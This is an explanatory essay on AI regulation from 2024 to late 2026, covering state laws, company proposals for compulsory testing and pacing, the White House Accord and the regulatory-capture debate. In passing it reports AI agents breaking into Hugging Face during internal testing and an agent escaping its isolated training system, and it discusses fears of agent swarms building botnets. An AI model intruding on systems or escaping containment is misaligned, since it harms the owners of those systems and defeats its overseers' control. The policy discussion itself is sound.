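Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible if those precautions failed. This was closer to reactive than to preventive regulation, and it had the same weakness as lawsuits in deterring catastrophes.

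Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, including one to drop a planned state division for frontier models. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. In that letter Anthropic (2024) still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred. But it thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

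Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

### Laws that require disclosure

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. Like SB 1047, it applies to the largest developers, but it has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. Newsom evidently accepted a size threshold once the duties were lighter.

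The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act into line with California's law. The amended act kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

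Illinois then went slightly further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes the three states' laws as the beginnings of a national standard (Lehane, 2026). He calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states align their laws first and Congress then adopts the common version. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed a California safety law because it wanted federal rules. As late as May 2025, Altman had warned senators against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

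Disclosure probably won over companies that had fought SB 1047 largely because it required little more of them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted voluntary policies much like the ones SB 1047 would have required, and a law that made everyone publish such a policy also bound rivals that had none. Disclosure laws do add a possible penalty for companies that misdescribe their own tests. In 2024, as Anthropic's letter pointed out, nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their tests.

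### Amodei's case for compulsory testing

On 10 June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He said that Anthropic could already see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew exactly what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the worst risks. In his view, disclosure suited that period because it would produce the evidence for a narrower and stronger law later.

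He thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability convinced him that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expects that biological risks may follow soon, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may come shortly after.

Amodei's proposal would require any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to be tested by a qualified outside body. This could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. If they showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit that power to the four areas and add protections against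 political favouritism. He also wants companies to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

For now he compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies build them badly. If the models come to resemble nuclear material instead, he thinks governments may need more aggressive measures, which he doesn't describe.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, but the timing counts somewhat against it. In August 2024 Amodei had told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He asked for them 22 months later, roughly on the schedule he had set out before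 Anthropic had any model like Mythos.

His proposed power to block releases wouldn't obviously cover automated research, because a company can use a model to do AI research without ever releasing it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so an inspection before release would have come too late.

### Whether evidence comes early enough

Waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives well before the catastrophe. Let *W* be the time between the first convincing warning and the catastrophe, *L* the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force, and *C* the time it takes to build a body that can do the testing. If a government starts building only once the law is in force, it needs

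$$W>L+C$$

If a government builds the testing body while legislators are still debating the law, it needs only enough warning to complete whichever takes longer.

Passing AI laws and building a system to test AI both take a long time. California's SB 53, a disclosure law, took effect almost two years after SB 1047 was introduced. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, and expects the testing system to take years to build.

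By Amodei's own estimates, a federal law begun in June 2026 might arrive after the systems he fears most. He says Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends last another year or two. He also concedes that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

His best defence is that, as he says, it was hard in those years to persuade most policymakers of anything but a hands-off approach. The veto of SB 1047 supports this. If the alternative to disclosure in 2024 was no law at all, choosing disclosure did not delay stronger regulation. But Anthropic was part of those politics, since it had pressed California to remove enforcement before harm from the bill.

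His argument about missing knowledge is weaker than it looks. Not knowing which tests matter is a good reason to avoid writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but not to delay creating the agency that will design them. Congress could have set up a testing agency in 2024, given it the power to block releases, and let it write the tests as evidence came in. Amodei's letter to Newsom itself recommended "very adaptable" regulation. The drawback is that the agency would have had broad powers and no settled criteria, which companies would have had good reason to fear.

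It also isn't clear that disclosure laws supplied the evidence that changed his mind. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when he published the essay, and his main example was his own company's model.

How much warning governments get may depend on the kind of danger. Amodei acted on evidence of what a model could do rather than on a disaster, and testers can often find a capability before criminals use it. Defenders against hacking can use that time to repair their software. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, so the same amount of time would help much less there.

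Governments can also act without a new law. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Axios called this improvised regulation. It was fast, but companies can't know in advance which results would count as safe.

### Who would test and who could block

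OpenAI published its plan about a week before Amodei's essay, and Hassabis published his on 14 July. The table compares the three.

| | Amodei (Anthropic) | OpenAI | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body | An industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories |
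| Is testing compulsory? | Yes | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Voluntary at first, compulsory once the tests prove reliable |
| Who can stop a release? | The federal government | Only the developer | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails can't enter the US market |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | The most capable, with no threshold given | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks |

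In *Behind the Curtain*, Axios presented the three company heads as converging on bodies that could limit access to dangerous models, but only Amodei's plan and the later stage of Hassabis's include one. Under OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

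OpenAI's plan would therefore require companies to take a test but not to pass it. Khan argues that the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. One House draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for a small pool of experts. Khan also questions OpenAI's wish to have CAISI certify a network of private assessors. With about five frontier developers to cover, the government might do the work faster and more independently itself.

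A serious argument against giving a single office the power to block models is that it could favour a president's friends or suppress a model for its political views. According to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the policy analyst Dean Ball thought OpenAI's plan reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified information, would keep the plan from turning into a licensing regime. But without the power to block, an agency could publish its findings and still be unable to stop a company that ignored them.

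The plan also differs greatly from Altman's position in 2023, when he asked senators for an agency that could withdraw a developer's licence. In June 2026 he urged Congress to fund testing and to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. By then he thought regulation was urgent. As AGI came closer, he wanted testing sooner but was less willing to let the state decide whether a system could be released. Perhaps he trusted government less, or perhaps he found a veto over OpenAI's next product harder to accept than one over a hypothetical future system.

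Altman's international proposals have changed less. In February 2026 he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. On 1 July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and assess risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that countries and companies would get access to the technology if they followed the rules. That gives countries without a frontier developer a strong incentive to comply, but it does much less to restrain the American companies that already have the models.

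In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cybersecurity, biological and other high-risk threats, and for signs of deception. It would initially design the tests with the companies, but later write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

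Hassabis thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, and he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Starting with voluntary tests is sensible given that timeline, because the testers can learn their job before a law passes. However, he doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved reliable, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. Industry funding also creates a risk of regulatory capture, which he tries to limit with a board that has an independent majority.

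Altman, Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and investors including Chamath Palihapitiya all praised the plan, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. These rivals may agree partly because the first stage would require little of them. Brookings made a similar point about the standards that AI executives had offered G7 leaders in June, arguing that governments should accept the offer but include civil society and make the results enforceable.

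The choice of threshold also affects who escapes the rules. A regulator can know before training starts how much computing power a model will use, but a company could build a dangerous model below a computing-power limit by training it on a stronger model's answers. A threshold based on benchmark scores would cover that model, but a regulator could apply it only after the model was built.

### Open models

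Compulsory testing is hardest to reconcile with open models. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The power to reverse a release, which Amodei wants, would do little for open models, so regulators would have to rely on the test before release. Khan notes that incident reporting is also limited, because the developer of an open model can't see how people use it.

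Supporters of open models draw a different conclusion because small firms and universities rely on downloadable models, and many researchers study safety by examining model weights, which closed developers keep secret. If a developer had to guarantee how others would modify its model, it might stop publishing weights, and the field would depend on a few large companies. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, open or closed, which would protect most academic work but not the strongest open models.

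In July 2026 technology companies published a letter in defence of open models. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. In Anthropic's reply three days later, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Supporters of open models could still worry, because a compulsory test that open models tend to fail could have much the same effect as a ban.

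Other opponents objected more to the power itself than to its effect on open models. The Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", though Axios reported that officials privately thought a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

### A way to slow down if necessary

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the number of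 signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day.

The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means to slow AI development, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They thought society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026) because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody could predict how much that would speed up progress. One such means might be a reliable way to check how much computing power a rival is using. This could take years to develop, so there is a good case for starting before anyone agrees that a slowdown is necessary.

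According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the employees also acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Each company might keep racing for fear that the others would, even if it preferred that they all slow down. Voluntary restraint doesn't solve that problem, but rules that bind every company could, if governments could verify compliance.

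The signatories were a small minority of staff, because Google and Meta alone employ more than 200,000 people. But most of those employees don't work on frontier models, and the signatories' seniority is more informative than their number. They also had money at stake, since many AI employees own shares whose value depends on fast growth.

Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the "need" to pace development with the White House. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he now supported legislation to slow AI, and linked the change to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents that month. The break-in at Hugging Face may well have made the subject harder to avoid, but on 14 July, before the public knew about the attack, Hassabis had already proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown.

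## AI developers' appeals to slow down, September to December 2026

In July 2026 AI company employees asked governments to prepare the means to slow AI development, in case that became necessary. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a slowdown was now necessary, and several of his main rivals agreed within hours. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of their own work, and Amodei was also asking for a law that could stop a company from training a model. The US government had responded with a voluntary agreement, and critics accused the companies of seeking rules that suited them.

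### Amodei's two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean models improve eight times as fast. If coding took half the time needed to develop a model and became eight times faster, and nothing else changed, development would be only about 1.8 times faster.

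Amodei's second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thought a swarm of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion from one incident.

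He described this as a worry and gave no probability. It assumes that agents' hacking ability will grow quickly while their behaviour stays about as bad, and that defenders won't keep up. The last assumption is debatable, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and a botnet can be built from the computers that remain vulnerable.

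Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

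The comparison is persuasive about laboratory research but leaves out other uses of time, such as setting up a testing agency. Amodei himself cites time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now, and slowing down three years earlier would also have provided it.

### From office passes to treaties

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

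1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements among competitors could break the law.
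3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step makes the others possible, since a company won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He likened the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

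The second step can't gain much time without the third. Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, he has estimated that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. The "extra year or two" he hoped for is longer than that. Tighter export controls on AI chips, which he also wants, might lengthen the lead but could make China less willing to cooperate.

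### Who agreed and who objected

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Musk preferred a different safeguard from Amodei's. That summer he had suggested that competitors spend a week or two examining each other's new models, because he doubted government officials would know whether a model was fit for release.

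Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. He didn't want "a handful of entities" to control the process and thought other countries and universities should have a say.

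Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were sufficient and that "we don't need any new laws". Liability deters catastrophes only weakly. Market forces are also limited, because customers avoid products that work badly for them but lose nothing when a developer's agents break into somebody else's computers. Nvidia also has a direct interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that companies use to train AI.

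### The White House Accord

President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Some legislators wanted the House of Representatives to stay in session to deal with the threat, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

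On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that he called morally binding. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta and Nvidia both signed, although their chief executives had just rejected a coordinated slowdown. Signing was consistent with that position, because a company that checks its own safety can still set its own pace.

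The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, set deadlines for four of its goals. Each company must hire auditors and have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December, and must set minimum standards by the end of January. Stan reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

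These measures may still be useful, because an auditor could find a problem that managers would rather fix than defend, and Congress could later make the standards compulsory. On Amodei's third step, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But his main request was to slow the development of more capable models, and none of these measures does that.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

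On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier and rest on five principles.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers that the government licenses, would test and audit models. The government could block training as well as release.
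- Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit would impose a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would pace the frontier by stopping companies from training or deploying models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The first two principles would close a gap in the June proposal, which covered only releases. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, which is similar to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

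In September, Amodei suggested limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving models as another way to control the pace of frontier development. He now prefers thresholds based on capability, because a company can get past them sooner by making its model safer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, should decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he seems to mean stopping the whole industry. An order to stop training one model until its safeguards improve is a narrower kind of pause.

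The waiting period would matter most if self-improvement became very fast. Suppose it takes *b* days to build a model with its predecessor's help, and the law adds a wait of *w* days before the new model may help in turn. The number of times a year that one generation can speed up the next is then at most

$$\frac{365}{b+w}$$

The table applies this to two invented building times.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
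|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, building models nine times faster would produce fewer than twice as many generations. The wait would slow development less in practice, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. A company might also release many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. An agency would therefore have to decide how much improvement triggers the wait and measure it reliably.

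### OpenAI's limits and a global pact

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding.

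That warning differs from Amodei's, which is mainly about models that are badly trained, badly guarded or misused. More time could in principle solve those problems. But if people can't oversee an AI far more intelligent than they are, even when its goals are good, better training alone isn't enough, and some limits may have to last.

OpenAI proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. For a text of *N* words it is

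$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Real models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better.

A company can calculate perplexity with little compute and use it to compare models over many years. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. Further training can make a model much better at hacking or at working as an agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen. OpenAI seems to recognise part of the problem, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what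 models do.

The larger gap concerns enforcement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei's answer to the last two questions was government enforcement: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

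Hassabis said much less that day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost everyone, including Trump and Xi, would accept that principle, so the pact's value would depend on how governments defined control and whether they could inspect one another's companies.

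### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture.

1. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators impose fixed costs, which are about the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. A large developer can spread those costs over one family of models and a large revenue. A small firm that makes many custom models would have to pay again and again.
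3. The rules would therefore hold back the large developers' smaller rivals.
4. That advantage is why Anthropic wants them.

The first two premises are plausible for any rule that applies to everyone. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but half of revenue for one earning $20 million. But Amodei's law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it shouldn't reach the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. It would still put challengers at a disadvantage, because they would start paying just as they became serious competitors. However, $10 million is modest for a company that can afford frontier training. California's SB 1047, for comparison, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to develop.

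VandeHei and Allen report another reply from safety advocates, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. This may be true, but it undermines the first reply, because a law that covers small models will impose the fixed costs on small firms. Defenders of the plan would have to exempt those models, accept the costs to small firms, or have the government pay for the tests.

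The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic could benefit from a rule and still support it out of fear. This rule would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training. Amodei adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for that protection.

Karpf (2026), a critic who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, wants stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that a company leading the race shouldn't design the rules for it. He says all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which had already adopted many of the practices it wanted governments to impose and could revise them whenever they got in its way.

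Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and the state can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator would be at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, so he expects evaluators on ordinary salaries to end up applying for jobs at the company they are checking. If funders invested in Anthropic pay them similar salaries, they aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to that between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

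Amodei had asked governments in September to make the evaluators compulsory. His November plan goes much further towards meeting Karpf's objection, because it gives the state the power to test models and block training. It doesn't fully settle who sets the pace, because a company that the law would regulate still writes the first draft. Congress could reduce that company's influence by taking evidence from independent researchers and smaller firms, and by having the government pay the evaluators. Karpf's criticism applies more to the Accord than to Amodei's law, because under the Accord each company hires its own auditor and can ignore the findings.

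Sacks and Karpf both suspect the industry's motives, but Sacks's argument leads to fewer rules for AI companies, while Karpf wants public authorities to write and enforce the rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has suggested that the commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable.

### What the companies gave up

A company can easily publish a warning, whether it is frightened or calculating. An action is better evidence of sincerity if a company that was only pretending would lose a lot by taking it. On the evening Amodei published his first essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Four days later, TechRadar noted that no company had named a model it would delay because of the new caution.

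By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced it to. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, though some headlines treated the two delays as one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture had begun working inside the company.

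Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. Investors seem not to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They may have expected a safer company to be worth more in the long run, or thought that new rules would hurt its rivals, as Sacks would predict. One morning's trading in a newly listed share can't show which explanation is right, but the rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

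Anthropic's trial version of the speed limit is much milder than the one it wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The proposed law would require a wait about four to six times as long. The gap doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that waited 90 days alone could fall far behind, but Anthropic hasn't tested the full rule it proposes.

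OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated system where it was being trained. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is weaker evidence of a willingness to slow down than a delay not prompted by an incident, because a responsible company would have paused, but so would one that only wanted to avoid another break-in and more lawsuits.

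Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This postponed a very large inflow of money, though the listing might have disappointed anyway because a rival was stronger. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Karpf had already concluded from the company's preparations to list that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

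Amodei's defence would be his "Race to the Top", the idea that a careful company can pull others towards better practices, most strongly when it is in the lead. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect may be real, but the argument could justify nearly any commercial decision, since more money and better models always help a company lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

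Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who share his fears. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Yet both companies intend to continue. The day before Hassabis endorsed the global pact, Google DeepMind attributed its latest model's gains to self-improvement.

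The evidence is consistent with the companies being sincerely alarmed and also wanting to win. They have accepted delays of weeks, but none has given up its competitive position. Legislators can judge Amodei's proposals without deciding how sincere he is, because a power to block dangerous training would work the same way whatever his reasons for requesting it.

### Nearer dates and stricter rules

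Amodei asked for stricter rules as the dangers he described came closer. The table sets his forecasts beside his requests.

| Date | What he expected | What he wanted from governments |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years | Deterrence after harm, with companies choosing their own precautions |
| January 2026 | AI able to build its successor by itself in perhaps one or two years | Transparency laws as a starting point |
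| June 2026 | "A country of geniuses" if trends last another year or two | Compulsory testing and a power to block releases |
| September 2026 | Agents able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of progress |
| November 2026 | "Everything is happening faster" | A 60- to 90-day wait and a power to block training |

The forecasts describe different events, so they aren't successive estimates of one date. The dates they predict changed less than the policies did. One to three years from August 2024 is August 2025 to August 2027, and six to twelve months from September 2026 is March to September 2027. Much of the danger came closer simply because time passed, and someone who had expected it in 2027 all along might still want stricter rules in 2026 than in 2024.

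Between January and June 2026 his stated timeline hardly changed, but he went from asking for transparency, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported as his preferred starting point, to asking for compulsory testing. He attributed this change to new evidence of what models could do, especially in hacking. The July attack then added evidence of how agents behave. Such evidence can justify stricter rules even if the expected date stays the same. His point about 2023 adds another reason, because he thinks a delay is more useful once researchers have models they can learn from.

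Timing explains the other companies' positions even less well. Altman and Amodei both say the danger is near, but only Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, when models were far weaker, so he evidently didn't need the latest warnings to favour a slowdown. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a slowdown after seeing the same attack and progress.

Politics also changed during those months. Amodei's first essay came about seven weeks before the midterm elections, shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a dire public warning. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Sacks raised the possibility of an "election-season psyop", but Amodei's second essay, published after the election, asked for more than the first. By then, however,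 the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A law was now more likely, so companies had more reason to help write it, whether they feared the technology or the legislation.

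## The fight over blocking US state AI laws

Between May 2025 and December 2026, Republicans in Congress and President Trump tried several times to stop American states from applying their own AI laws. Each attempt forced people who favour regulation in general to take a position on a specific proposal. Most voters opposed blocking the states, but half would let Congress take over once it passes its own rules. Much of the opposition was also about protecting children rather than preventing a catastrophe.

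Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, as it did for the privacy of medical records, or a single rule that states may not add to. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them.

A president can't block state AI laws alone, because an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, not a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025. The group is right about presidents, but its claim is a little too strong about agencies, which can override state laws where Congress has given them authority over the subject. Companies can also argue in court that a state law burdens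 trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

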